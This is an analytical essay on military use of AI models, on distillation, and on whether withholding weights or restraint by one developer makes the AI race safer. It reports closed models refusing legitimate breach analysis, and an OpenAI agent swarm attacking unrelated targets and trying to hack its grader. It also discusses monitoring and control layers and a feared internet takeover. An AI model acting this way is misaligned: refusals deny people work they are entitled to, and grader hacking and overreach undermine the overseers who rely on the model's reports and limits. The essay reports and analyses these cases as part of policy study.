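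A state's actions can also reveal its secret lead. The published design of DES resisted an attack that outsiders had never heard of, and cryptographers who examined it worked out several of IBM's unpublished design rules. These rules strengthened the cipher, though many had suspected a deliberate weakness. A state might similarly reveal a lead in AI by carrying out an unusually skilful cyberattack or abruptly replacing encryption that everyone else considers safe. Because the state knows this, it may leave its lead unused, which keeps the secret but limits the benefit.

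Flyorov could learn something from physicists' silence because they normally published. Leading American AI companies now keep most of their best methods private for commercial reasons, so a team that stopped publishing to work for the government would not stand out, though colleagues might still notice where it had gone. Chinese laboratories publish much more, and outsiders would have reason to worry if DeepSeek's or Moonshot's best-known researchers all stopped publishing at once. But the companies might also have caught up with the frontier and, like their American competitors, no longer want to share their methods.

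## What military programmes take from civilian work, and whom withholding delays

China's army relies heavily on civilian AI. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) draws on thousands of AI tenders, or requests for bids, that the People's Liberation Army published over three years. Army units asked for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies. As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, China's most capable models are built by its commercial laboratories rather than its government. Whether a civilian developer can slow such an army by withholding its work depends on how the army obtains that work.

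Papers, patents and tenders provide most of the evidence. A research paper shows that someone built and tested something, a patent shows that someone claims an invention, and a tender shows that a unit wanted to buy something. None of them proves that soldiers use the result, so the record probably includes projects that came to nothing. It probably also omits some real uses, because armies have good reason to keep their most sensitive purchases off public websites.

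### Llama on both sides in 2024

Reuters reported on 1 November 2024 that Chinese military researchers had adapted Meta's Llama 2 13B, an American open-weight model (reprinted in Dawn as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, 2024). The six researchers, some of them at institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, trained the model further on military dialogues. They called the result ChatBIT and intended it to process intelligence and answer commanders' questions.

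Their paper, published that June, reported that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were about 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4. It did not explain how they had measured this, or whether anyone had put the system into service. Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, doubted that they had achieved much with only 100,000 dialogue records, when other models learn from trillions of tokens. The comparison is a little unfair, because Meta had already done that expensive training for Llama, and adapting a trained model takes far less data. A second paper, by two researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC, described using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic warfare from aircraft. Both papers are evidence of research, but not of a working weapon.

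Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company called any use by the Chinese army unauthorised. But it had few ways to enforce the ban, because anyone could download the model files. Meta also said the role of "a single, and outdated" version of an American model was irrelevant, given how much China was investing in AI.

Days later, Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, announced that Meta was making Llama available to American defence and security agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Scale AI was adapting the model to help plan operations and identify adversaries' weaknesses, and Oracle was using it to summarise aircraft maintenance documents. In September 2025, Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* extended the offer to allied governments. MediaPost's *Meta Makes Its AI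 Models Available To US Military, Government Allies* mentions a pilot project with the US Army to speed up routine repairs. Most of these accounts come from Meta itself, and they describe the tasks without measuring the results.

American agencies and Chinese researchers could download the same weights. Meta's permission gave the Americans a legal right to use them, along with contractors to adapt them and secure computers to run them on. Openness therefore helped both armies, though the American one had more support for using the model.

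### Chinese models in Chinese military tenders

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, giving the Chinese army a strong open model from its own country. Reuters found a dozen army tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, in an investigation carried by The Jerusalem Post that October.

A later set of records comes from a joint report that the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published on 20 November 2026. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises the main cases. Together with those of McFaul and Bresnick, they include:

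| Date of tender | Model | Requested use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | A military office network | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek | A practice range for hacking | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B | Modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, flight-path analysis and comparing images | McFaul and Bresnick |
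| January 2026 | DeepSeek and Qwen | Servers for a command system | IANS |

Other tenders specify DeepSeek models to coordinate groups of unmanned vehicles and to support propaganda and "psychological attack". The hacking range had to offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The House committees cite a notice dated 10 July with the same two phrases, which may belong to the same project. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the army had used DeepSeek.

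The May 2025 request also shows how hard it is to separate one country's contribution from another's. The 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek released in January 2025 was a version of Meta's Llama, retrained on R1's outputs. If the laboratory meant that model, it was asking for a Chinese model built on American weights, to run on 16 American chips that the United States had banned from export to China.

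Some projects went beyond the tender stage. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (October 2025) found that companies, most of them private, had won contracts to build DeepSeek tools for the army. A leading designer of the J-15 and J-35 fighters said his team was using DeepSeek in its research. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco presented the P60, a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that it says can perform combat-support tasks autonomously at 50 kilometres an hour. Beihang University filed a patent on using DeepSeek to help drone swarms deal with small, slow aircraft. Reuters could not establish whether all the products had been built.

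Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that a DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they thought would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. Even if it is true, it shows only that the system is fast, and a commander would also need to know whether its assessments were right.

According to the Jamestown Foundation, specialists at the Chinese army's artillery and air defence academy judged DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous platforms in the field. They found the more compact V3 better suited, but worse at deep reasoning and prone to unstable outputs such as "over-aggressive target assignments". Chinese defence institutes also complained of variable delays and of results they could not reproduce when the network was under stress.

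The size of the purchases also suggests an early stage. Most of the 2023 and 2024 tenders examined in *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) had fairly small budgets and short schedules, often three to six months. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the study, reads this as a sign of experiments and prototypes. An army can still learn quickly what works by running many cheap experiments.

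The army may also be going directly to the companies. The House committees reported that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters in Beijing several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but could not say what the visitors discussed.

### Training on the outputs of American models

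Chinese defence researchers have also used closed American models. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents at the end of July 2026 and found widespread use of distillation. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation had analysed over 60 of them. AsiaOne carries the Reuters report as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), and Cheung gives his own account in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026).

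The clearest military case comes from PLA Unit 96941. Reuters describes the unit as working on intelligence and cyberwarfare, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles. Its researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code and used those summaries to train a Chinese model that the army could run entirely on its own networks. In a 2025 paper, the researchers reported no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision. This is better evidence than a tender because they built the system and compared it with GPT-3.5. But summarising code is a modest task, and GPT-3.5 was already an old model.

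Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a system that sorts social media posts. They proposed using the system for monitoring and content moderation, which is closer to policing than to war.

Reuters also describes distillation projects at two military institutions that have more obvious uses in combat. One, from 2024, shrank an image-processing model to fit on a drone, to help with navigation and targeting after the drone lost contact with its operators. The other ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated naval operations. Reuters does not indicate that the larger model was American in either case. Engineers everywhere use distillation to shrink their own models, so a military paper about distillation does not necessarily describe a transfer from abroad.

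There is some evidence that distillation has also shaped the general Chinese models that the army buys. A team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences got Qwen-Max to output that it was Anthropic's Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 to output that OpenAI had created it. These outputs suggest distillation, but a model can also learn such sentences from web pages where people have posted other chatbots' answers. The Trump administration alleges that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distillation, which Moonshot denies.

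Cheung concludes that distillation plays an important but not decisive role in Chinese AI. He warns that one or two years pass between an experiment and its publication, so these papers describe work on the American models of 2023 and 2024. Current military systems could be considerably better than any the papers describe.

### Which routes a closed policy shuts

Under a closed policy, a developer publishes neither its research nor its weights but still sells access to its models. The effect differs by route:

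| Route | Documented case | Effect of a closed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | Chinese institutes work from the same literature as everyone else | Removes one developer's new papers |
| Open weights | ChatBIT, built on Llama | Removes one developer's future models; earlier copies and other companies' models remain |
| Distillation | Code summaries from GPT-3.5 | Leaves the route open as long as outsiders can buy or borrow access |
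| Purchase | Claude for American agencies | Leaves the developer free to choose its customers |
| Theft | None among these cases | Leaves the route open, and gives spies more to look for |

Publications are the hardest of these to trace, because a researcher who learns from a paper may leave no sign of it beyond a citation. CSET counted 370 Chinese institutions whose researchers had published papers related to general AI. Its lead analyst, William Hannas, told Reuters in 2024 that China's best scientists collaborated too closely with America's for anyone to exclude them from new developments. Leading American companies now publish less of their work, so less of it probably spreads through publications than in 2024.

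Distillation is the main weakness of a closed policy. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, points out that any paying customer can collect the outputs needed for distillation. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, yet the researchers at the North University of China used it. A Chinese legal scholar whom Cheung cites considers the companies' contractual bans on distillation practically unenforceable. According to Fudan University, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to coordinate countermeasures through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. These measures can make distillation slower and more expensive, but a company could rule it out only by giving up most of its customers.

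Buying commercial models mainly benefits the developer's own government. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* reported that by late 2024 Anthropic was offering Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon. Elbaum writes that the Pentagon's most advanced systems now depend on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Open weights still appeal to an army that wants to run a model on isolated computers, and OpenAI's open models have drawn significant interest from the American military, according to CSET's *The AI arms race's sneakiest tactic* (2026).

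### How long withholding delays each actor

In Commey's model, theft, distillation and waiting for a foreign laboratory's release are ways to obtain a substitute, meaning another AI model with about the same capability as the one a laboratory withholds. A spy agency might use any of these routes, while a hospital may only be able to wait for a release.

The calculation goes as follows:

1. Each actor obtains a substitute at a random time, at a rate of λ per year. The average wait is 1/λ years.
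2. By time t, the actor has obtained one with probability 1 − e^(−λt), even if the laboratory withholds its model.
3. If the laboratory releases the model, the actor has it with certainty.
4. Release therefore matters only if the actor would still have been without a substitute, which has probability e^(−λt). If the capability is worth q to the actor, release adds q·e^(−λt) to its expected capability at time t.

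For illustration, Commey sets the yearly rate of finding a substitute at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait about 13 and 17 months on average. Within a year, the adversary has a 61 per cent chance of finding a substitute and the defender a 50 per cent chance. If the model is equally useful to both (q = 1), release adds 0.39 to the adversary's expected capability and 0.50 to the defender's.

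The paper's main calculations make the model somewhat more useful to the adversary, with a q of 1.10 compared with 0.95 for the defender. This changes the answer for the first few months:

| Time after release | Adversary (q = 1) | Defender (q = 1) | Adversary (q = 1.10) | Defender (q = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 2 years | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

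With the unequal values, release adds more to the adversary's capability for about the first seven months and more to the defender's after that. Someone worried about an attack next month and someone planning defences for next year could therefore use the same numbers and disagree about whom release helps more.

Withholding a model reduces defenders' capability more than a military rival's if the defenders are slower to find substitutes and the model is about as useful to both. The rival can easily be the one that loses more. If defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 per year and the rival at 0.2, release adds 0.82 to the rival's capability after a year and only 0.22 to the defenders'.

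A hosted model may also fail defenders when they need it. During the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. They first tried commercial closed models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. They then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also kept the evidence inside the company. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to one of its own research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Commey notes that this is one incident and does not show whether publishing more weights would have prevented the attack.

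### Why this does not settle whether to release

Release can add more to defenders' capability than to an adversary's and still reduce safety. Suppose it adds 0.50 units to defenders and 0.39 to an adversary, but each unit lets the adversary do twice as much damage as it lets defenders prevent. Release then enables 0.78 units of damage and prevents only 0.50. Attackers could have this advantage because they may need only one weak spot, whereas a defender has to test a repair and get thousands of organisations to install it.

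Release also reaches criminals and vandals who have neither spies nor laboratories. If they find substitutes at a rate close to zero, they gain almost the full value of the model from its release, and for much longer than a state would. Built-in safeguards can discourage some of them even if an intelligence agency can easily remove the safeguards. Nobody can recall published weights if the model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer expected.

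Commey combines these effects to compare four policies: permanent control, early access for chosen defenders followed by public release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with few restrictions. At the baseline values, early access for defenders scores slightly higher than safeguarded release, and both score clearly higher than permanent control. But Commey chose those values for illustration. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, permanent control is best in 18 per cent. That share falls to 8 per cent if the assumptions vary within narrower limits and rises to 32 per cent within wider ones, so a laboratory cannot use the model to choose a policy until somebody measures the inputs.

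Early access helps only if defenders finish their work before the adversary finds a substitute and before the public release. In Commey's baseline example, defenders given early access take about five months on average, and a three-month head start succeeds 42 per cent of the time and a one-year head start 70 per cent. A longer head start could not raise the success rate above 72 per cent, because the adversary sometimes finds a substitute first. In another example, with slower defenders and a faster adversary, a one-year head start succeeds only 11 per cent of the time.

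Anthropic tried something similar in April 2026. It initially limited its Mythos model, which is very good at finding software flaws, to 40 organisations in the United States and Britain that supply technology for critical infrastructure, according to ASIS International. Chinese banks, energy companies and government agencies ran much of the same software but had no access to the model. The restriction kept a potential weapon from China's army, but it also prevented Chinese banks from using the model to defend their systems.

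Elbaum would also give the Pentagon a head start by stationing military liaisons inside AI companies and giving the armed forces exclusive access to breakthrough models for a period before the public gets them. That could help the American military stay ahead, but it would do little for a hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software, unless the Pentagon shared what it found.

### A rival state with its own laboratory

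If a rival state already has an adequate substitute, withholding a model no longer reduces that state's capability. Withholding can still keep the model from criminals, but it also keeps it from defenders. In this case, Commey's condition no longer includes the rival state, and release is better if the yearly benefit to defenders and other users, minus the yearly harm from added misuse, exceeds the yearly equivalent of the loss from being unable to recall the weights.

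China meets this description for many ordinary uses. In November 2026 Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) calls the largest open model in the world. But a substitute for one task may be useless for another. In July Kimi K3 could replace the leading American models for writing web pages but not for hacking. A Chinese military unit therefore already had what it needed for software summaries but lacked the best available hacking tool.

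The model's formula fits a thief better than a state laboratory. It assumes a constant rate, so a substitute that has not yet arrived is as likely to arrive next week as in any later week. A laboratory that follows the frontier at a steady distance is more predictable. If it is always six months behind, withholding a frontier model delays the state for six months and then has no effect. An exponential model with the same average wait implies that release adds 0.61 after three months and 0.14 after a year, but the correct figures are 1 and 0. The exponential model therefore understates the value of withholding during the first six months and overstates it afterwards.

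If the routes are independent, Commey's overall rate is the sum of their rates. As an invented example, suppose the adversary's 0.95 consists of 0.50 from its own laboratory, 0.30 from distillation and 0.15 from theft. A developer that stopped distillation completely would lower the total to 0.65 and lengthen the average wait from about 13 months to 18. Keeping weights private delays the adversary more if the developer also closes the other routes, but adds little delay if the adversary's own laboratory is fast enough by itself.

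The model assumes that adversaries and defenders find their substitutes independently. Open Chinese AI models break that assumption, because the Chinese army and an American hospital can download DeepSeek's or Moonshot's weights on the same day. But Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised chips, which an army can get more easily than a hospital can.

Commey also calculates how releasing a finished model affects society's welfare, which leaves out the race to build the next one. A rival laboratory could train a released frontier model further or use its outputs to train a model of its own. Even a state that would have matched the released model within six months might then build the next one sooner.

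To judge whether withholding a particular model would hinder such a state, someone would need to estimate at least five things:

- **The state's wait for the specific capability.** General test scores are a poor guide if the concern is hacking or weapons design. Estimates would have to include unreleased models and stolen ones.
- **Its delay in putting a model to use.** DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the tender for a hacking range with DeepSeek came in March. It took about two months for a unit to ask for the system, but the tender does not reveal when, or whether, it arrived.
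- **The improvement over what the army already has.** A better model adds little if the old one already does the job, or if poor data and unreliable networks are the real limits.
- **The same delays for defenders.** These run until they have installed a working repair, and include the time to get permission when a closed model refuses legitimate work.
- **The number of less capable attackers** who would gain the ability only through release, and the harm they would do.

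Governments can change some of these figures. The Republican chairmen of the two House committees want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and critical infrastructure, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). Such a ban might protect those systems from hidden flaws in the models, but American defenders would lose a substitute that the Chinese army would still have. If an American developer then withheld its own weights, it would delay the defenders for longer than it would without the ban, but would not delay the army any longer.

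## Whether one careful developer makes the race safer

Withholding a model does little against a state that is close behind with a laboratory of its own. A developer that worries about careless rivals can instead try to reach the frontier before them and behave well there. OpenAI's founders had a version of this plan in 2015, when they wanted someone other than Google to get to advanced AI first, and it is still the reason Anthropic's leaders give for building the systems they warn about. The argument has four premises:

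1. Somebody will build advanced AI whatever any one developer does.
2. A careful developer at the front can pause before a dangerous step, set norms that rivals copy, find safety methods and advise governments.
3. It will stay careful under pressure.
4. Its entry does not speed up the others or create new rivals, at least not by enough to cancel the good it does.

### The case for joining

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when many actors can build powerful AI, the chance of disaster depends on how they train it, what safeguards they add and whether they will hold a model back when something looks wrong, so it is not fixed. A company that does these things well can also make other companies' models safer. Rivals can adopt its published safety methods, its reputation attracts staff whom rivals also want, and its public analyses of risk help outsiders oversee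 the industry.

He calls this the "Race to the Top", and stresses that it does not mean rushing to finish a safe AI before someone else finishes an unsafe one. His main example is recruitment. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

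This claim rests on the word of someone with a stake in it, and he does not say how many practices have spread this way. It is still plausible among companies that compete for the same few researchers. It is much less plausible for a foreign military laboratory, which loses no recruits to Anthropic and has no customers to impress. Such a laboratory can use published safety methods but faces little of the pressure to adopt them.

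Defending against dangerous AI is a better reason to join a race that includes armies. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best tools for stopping AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. A developer can help with this without finishing first, but it must be close enough to the front to understand the attacks.

### Whether AI would come anyway

The first premise is close to certain now that several companies in two countries are within months of each other. It was less obvious when OpenAI began, because DeepMind was then well ahead of everyone else.

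But safety also depends on when AI arrives. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment. By the same reasoning, a developer that brings those models forward by a year does about as much harm as a year's delay would do good, and it is a weak defence that someone else would have built them eventually.

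The premise is also weaker for military AI than for AI in general. The Pentagon buys its most advanced models from companies, and the Chinese army relies on Chinese companies whose models have probably learned from American ones. A careful developer may therefore be trying to stay ahead of military programmes that its own work helps.

### The case against adding a competitor

*OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay posted on LessWrong in 2017, attacks the fourth premise. It runs as follows:

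1. DeepMind had a comfortable lead, so it could afford to stop and check its work if it came close to something dangerous.
2. OpenAI's arrival gave it a credible competitor and removed that comfort. However dangerous DeepMind would have been alone, a close race made it more dangerous.
3. Each side trusts itself more than the other. If one team starts to rush, the other may release a system that is probably safe, but that it has not finished checking, in order to get there first.
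4. OpenAI also published its results, which made it easier for further competitors to appear, including some who cared less about safety.

The essay treats it as more likely that neither laboratory was doing anything relevant to superintelligence. In that case, OpenAI would have done harm by drawing money, talent and attention away from long-term safety research. In 2026, leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, so the worry about a race looks more important than the worry about diverted resources.

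The essay leaves out governments. It assumes that without OpenAI the leader would have had no close competitor, which would not be true if a capable state programme existed. One commenter on the essay most feared a different race, between states or criminals who build dangerous AI on purpose and researchers who build AI to defend against them. The defenders cannot make anyone safer by staying out of that race.

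The argument also applies to later entrants. Amodei, whom the essay mentions as one of the OpenAI researchers working on safety, later co-founded Anthropic, which became another close competitor. Any group that distrusts the existing leaders has the same reason to start its own laboratory, which then gives the next group one more rival to distrust.

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* puts rough numbers on the cost of entry. In this model, in which developers compete for a commercial prize during AI's takeoff, every additional rival gives the others more reason to hurry:

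| Number of developers | Compute spent on research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The first row follows from Gan's formula, because a developer with no rivals chooses the same pace that a common rule would set. The figures assume that each newcomer brings its own compute, and that the industry's total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of developers. If each developer instead adds a fixed danger of its own, the total risk still rises with the number of developers in every case Gan calculated.

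The table covers only developers who are equally careful, so it leaves out the good that a more careful entrant might do. Suppose a third developer races like the other two, but publishes methods that make everyone's safety research one and a half times as productive. Gan's other results put the risk at 59 per cent in that case, still more than the 53 per cent with two developers and no such methods. If safety research becomes twice as productive, the risk falls to 44 per cent. The newcomer would therefore have to come fairly close to doubling the productivity of everyone's safety research before its entry reduced the risk.

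The scenario is only an illustration, and a real newcomer might displace a careless developer instead of adding to the total. A newcomer would also matter less in an already crowded industry, since going from three developers to four adds only 6 percentage points. So the argument against entry was stronger in 2015 than it would be for a company founded now.

Amodei concedes part of the objection when he writes that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A leader can speed up its rivals without publishing anything, just by showing what is possible, as OpenAI did with its first reasoning model.

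### Whether it stays careful

Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead to keep to its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders cannot easily check either claim, because they cannot see the lead the company would otherwise have had, and the promise to stop relies on the judgement of people whose work and fortunes depend on continuing.

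A developer can move far from its original plans. OpenAI was founded to publish its work but now keeps its best models closed. Good intentions can also fail to prevent incidents. Amodei writes that in the Hugging Face break-in, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

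A careful developer can also hold sincere principles that match its interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's head, Amodei, that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, which would tend to keep the leader in front.

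That is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to set the pace. It does not show that the current pace is safe, and Amodei himself wants governments to be involved.

### How much one developer's restraint achieves

Suppose the third premise is true, and one of three developers slows down and stays slow. Gan calculates how the other two respond. All three start at the pace given above for three developers:

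| Restrained developer's research | Rivals' research | Risk if only one restrains itself | Risk if a rule binds all three | Share of the rule's benefit achieved by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The rivals slow down, but only partly. With one developer almost out of the contest, each of the other two can expect a larger share of the prize and has more to lose in a catastrophe. But they still compete with each other, so they continue to spend over a third of their compute on research.

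The rivals may not slow down even partially. If the prize is worth less than three times what each developer would have without winning it, a small amount of restraint by one makes the other two speed up. In Gan's baseline the prize is worth exactly three times that amount, so slight restraint has no effect on the rivals and only a large cut slows them.

In the first row, where the third developer does almost no capability research, the risk is 57 per cent. With only two developers, it is 53 per cent. The comparison is loose because of how Gan spreads the danger over different numbers of developers, but restraint alone does not seem to make up for joining the race. To make this race safer, a careful developer would have to change what the others do.

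A careful developer could make the race safer through its safety methods, its influence on norms or its advice to governments. Gan's calculation leaves all of these out. Its figures are therefore evidence against one developer slowing down alone, but not against the whole of Amodei's plan, which aims at rules for everyone.

### From careful practice to a common pace

Amodei's proposals became more demanding during 2026. In June he published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on how slowly legislation moves compared with AI. He wanted mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

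By September he wanted developers to slow down as well. He had thought this made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to help build its successors, which had sped up progress drastically since about the summer, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

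- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts, such as staff from METR, would work inside each company with access like an employee's. They would check its training as well as its finished models.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where competition law gets in the way.
- **Coordination with authoritarian governments.** The United States would seek agreements with China as far as it could verify them, and would keep its export controls on chips.

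Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, but evaluators alone do not slow a company down. The other steps depend on other companies and governments.

In November Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself, for example by requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following this framework voluntarily. He still opposed a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

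His employees and competitors had already explained why so much of the plan depends on others. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), up from 1,134 on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They said that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI's growing ability to do AI research. The tools for slowing the whole frontier do not yet exist, they said, and they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them.

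The signatories included Amodei, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. If anyone could slow these laboratories, they could, so their signatures are good evidence that they do not expect one company to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

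The letter is weaker evidence about what is possible. Its signatories are self-selected, and an executive who says that competition prevents restraint is also excusing a lack of it. They asked for the ability to slow down but did not agree on when to use it or by how much. Still, their account matches Gan's result that a voluntary pledge to go slowly would not last, because each developer would gain by breaking it.

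Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. By calling the request "moat-digging", the administration implies that it suspects, as Karpf does, that the leading companies want protection from competitors.

### Why the White House Accord leaves the speed alone

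President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

- monitoring of what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use
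- an internal team to check that the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the others and make sure that the company fixes any problems

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though its signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law.

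Gan finds that the Accord does not slow the race in the model. Audits affect safety work, but each company still decides how much compute to use to make its AI systems stronger, and still gains as much from speeding up as it would without the Accord. Making the four layers compulsory would not change that.

The audits could still lower the risk if they led companies to do more for safety. If every developer raised the share of its compute used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, even though developers would give up some of the added safety to go faster, raising the share used for research from 50 to 75 per cent. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4 per cent.

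Gan may be a little too pessimistic about the effect on speed. A company that promises to fix the problems its auditors find may need weeks to do so, and the model leaves out such delays. But a company under pressure can choose a quick fix, and the quoted text does not require it to stop training in the meantime.

### Programmes outside the rules

The Accord imposes duties on companies that train and deploy frontier models. Although a president signed the Accord, the quoted text does not mention AI that a government builds for itself. Amodei's outline is also about frontier companies, and he describes its first element, risk assessment, as an extension of what Anthropic has long supported for commercially released models.

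American military AI comes under separate rules. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum about AI in national security places responsibility in a chain of command that runs from the people through the president to the soldier. Commanders, directors and agency heads must make sure their organisations meet their obligations. Military officers would therefore oversee military AI, without outside auditors like those companies have promised to hire.

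Rules for companies would still affect much of American military AI, because the armed forces mostly use commercial models. If a law made Anthropic or OpenAI test each model before using it to build the next, the military version would normally come from the same line of tested models. The rules would not cover a model that an agency trained in its own data centre, and they might stop applying to a company that the government took over. Congress could close both gaps by writing the law to cover government projects, since it can bind agencies as well as companies.

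One careful developer cannot bind a foreign military. That would take an agreement, and the signs in the autumn of 2026 were mixed. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the president's refusal on 2 October, days after he signed the Accord and despite progress at a summit with President Xi. Amodei, however, welcomed a hotline the White House had set up with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help both governments respond to an accident, but it does not limit how fast either develops AI.

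### How many months a lead can buy

Whether a developer's restraint gives a foreign programme the lead depends on how long the delay is compared with the lead. If the foreign programme keeps its own pace, the leader loses a month of lead for every month it postpones its next advance. A developer six months ahead could wait 90 days twice, or 60 days three times, before the programme drew level, and the developer would fall behind during the next wait.

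Gan's scenario gives an idea of how much safety those months would buy. Suppose a common rule binds all three civilian developers, and a foreign military programme is six months behind them. At full speed the civilians finish the takeoff in 18 months and the programme finishes in 24. The civilians can therefore take up to 24 months without losing first place. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, they could cut research from 50 per cent of their compute to about 19 per cent, and the risk from their own systems would fall from 75 to roughly 61 per cent. The same calculation for other leads gives:

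| Lead over the military programme | Longest takeoff that still finishes level | Compute spent on research | Risk from civilian systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 50% | 75% |
| 4 months | 22 months | 25% | 66% |
| 6 months | 24 months | 19% | about 61% |
| 12 months | 30 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| 51 months | 69 months | 0.06% | 6% |

A six-month lead therefore gives the civilians about a fifth of the safety they would get from a common rule if they had no outside rival. They would need a lead of more than four years to get the full benefit, and nobody claims to have one. The risk in the table also excludes any disaster that the military programme causes.

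The example is pessimistic in assuming that the programme arrives on the same date whatever the civilians do. A programme that copies civilian work will slow down when there is less to copy. If its arrival slips by one month for every two months that the civilians slow down, a six-month lead allows a delay of 12 months, and the risk falls to 47 per cent. Export controls could have a similar effect by slowing the programme directly. Amodei's hope of gaining "an extra year or two" without losing the American lead depends on effects like these, or on an agreement with China, because a lead of about six months is too short alone.

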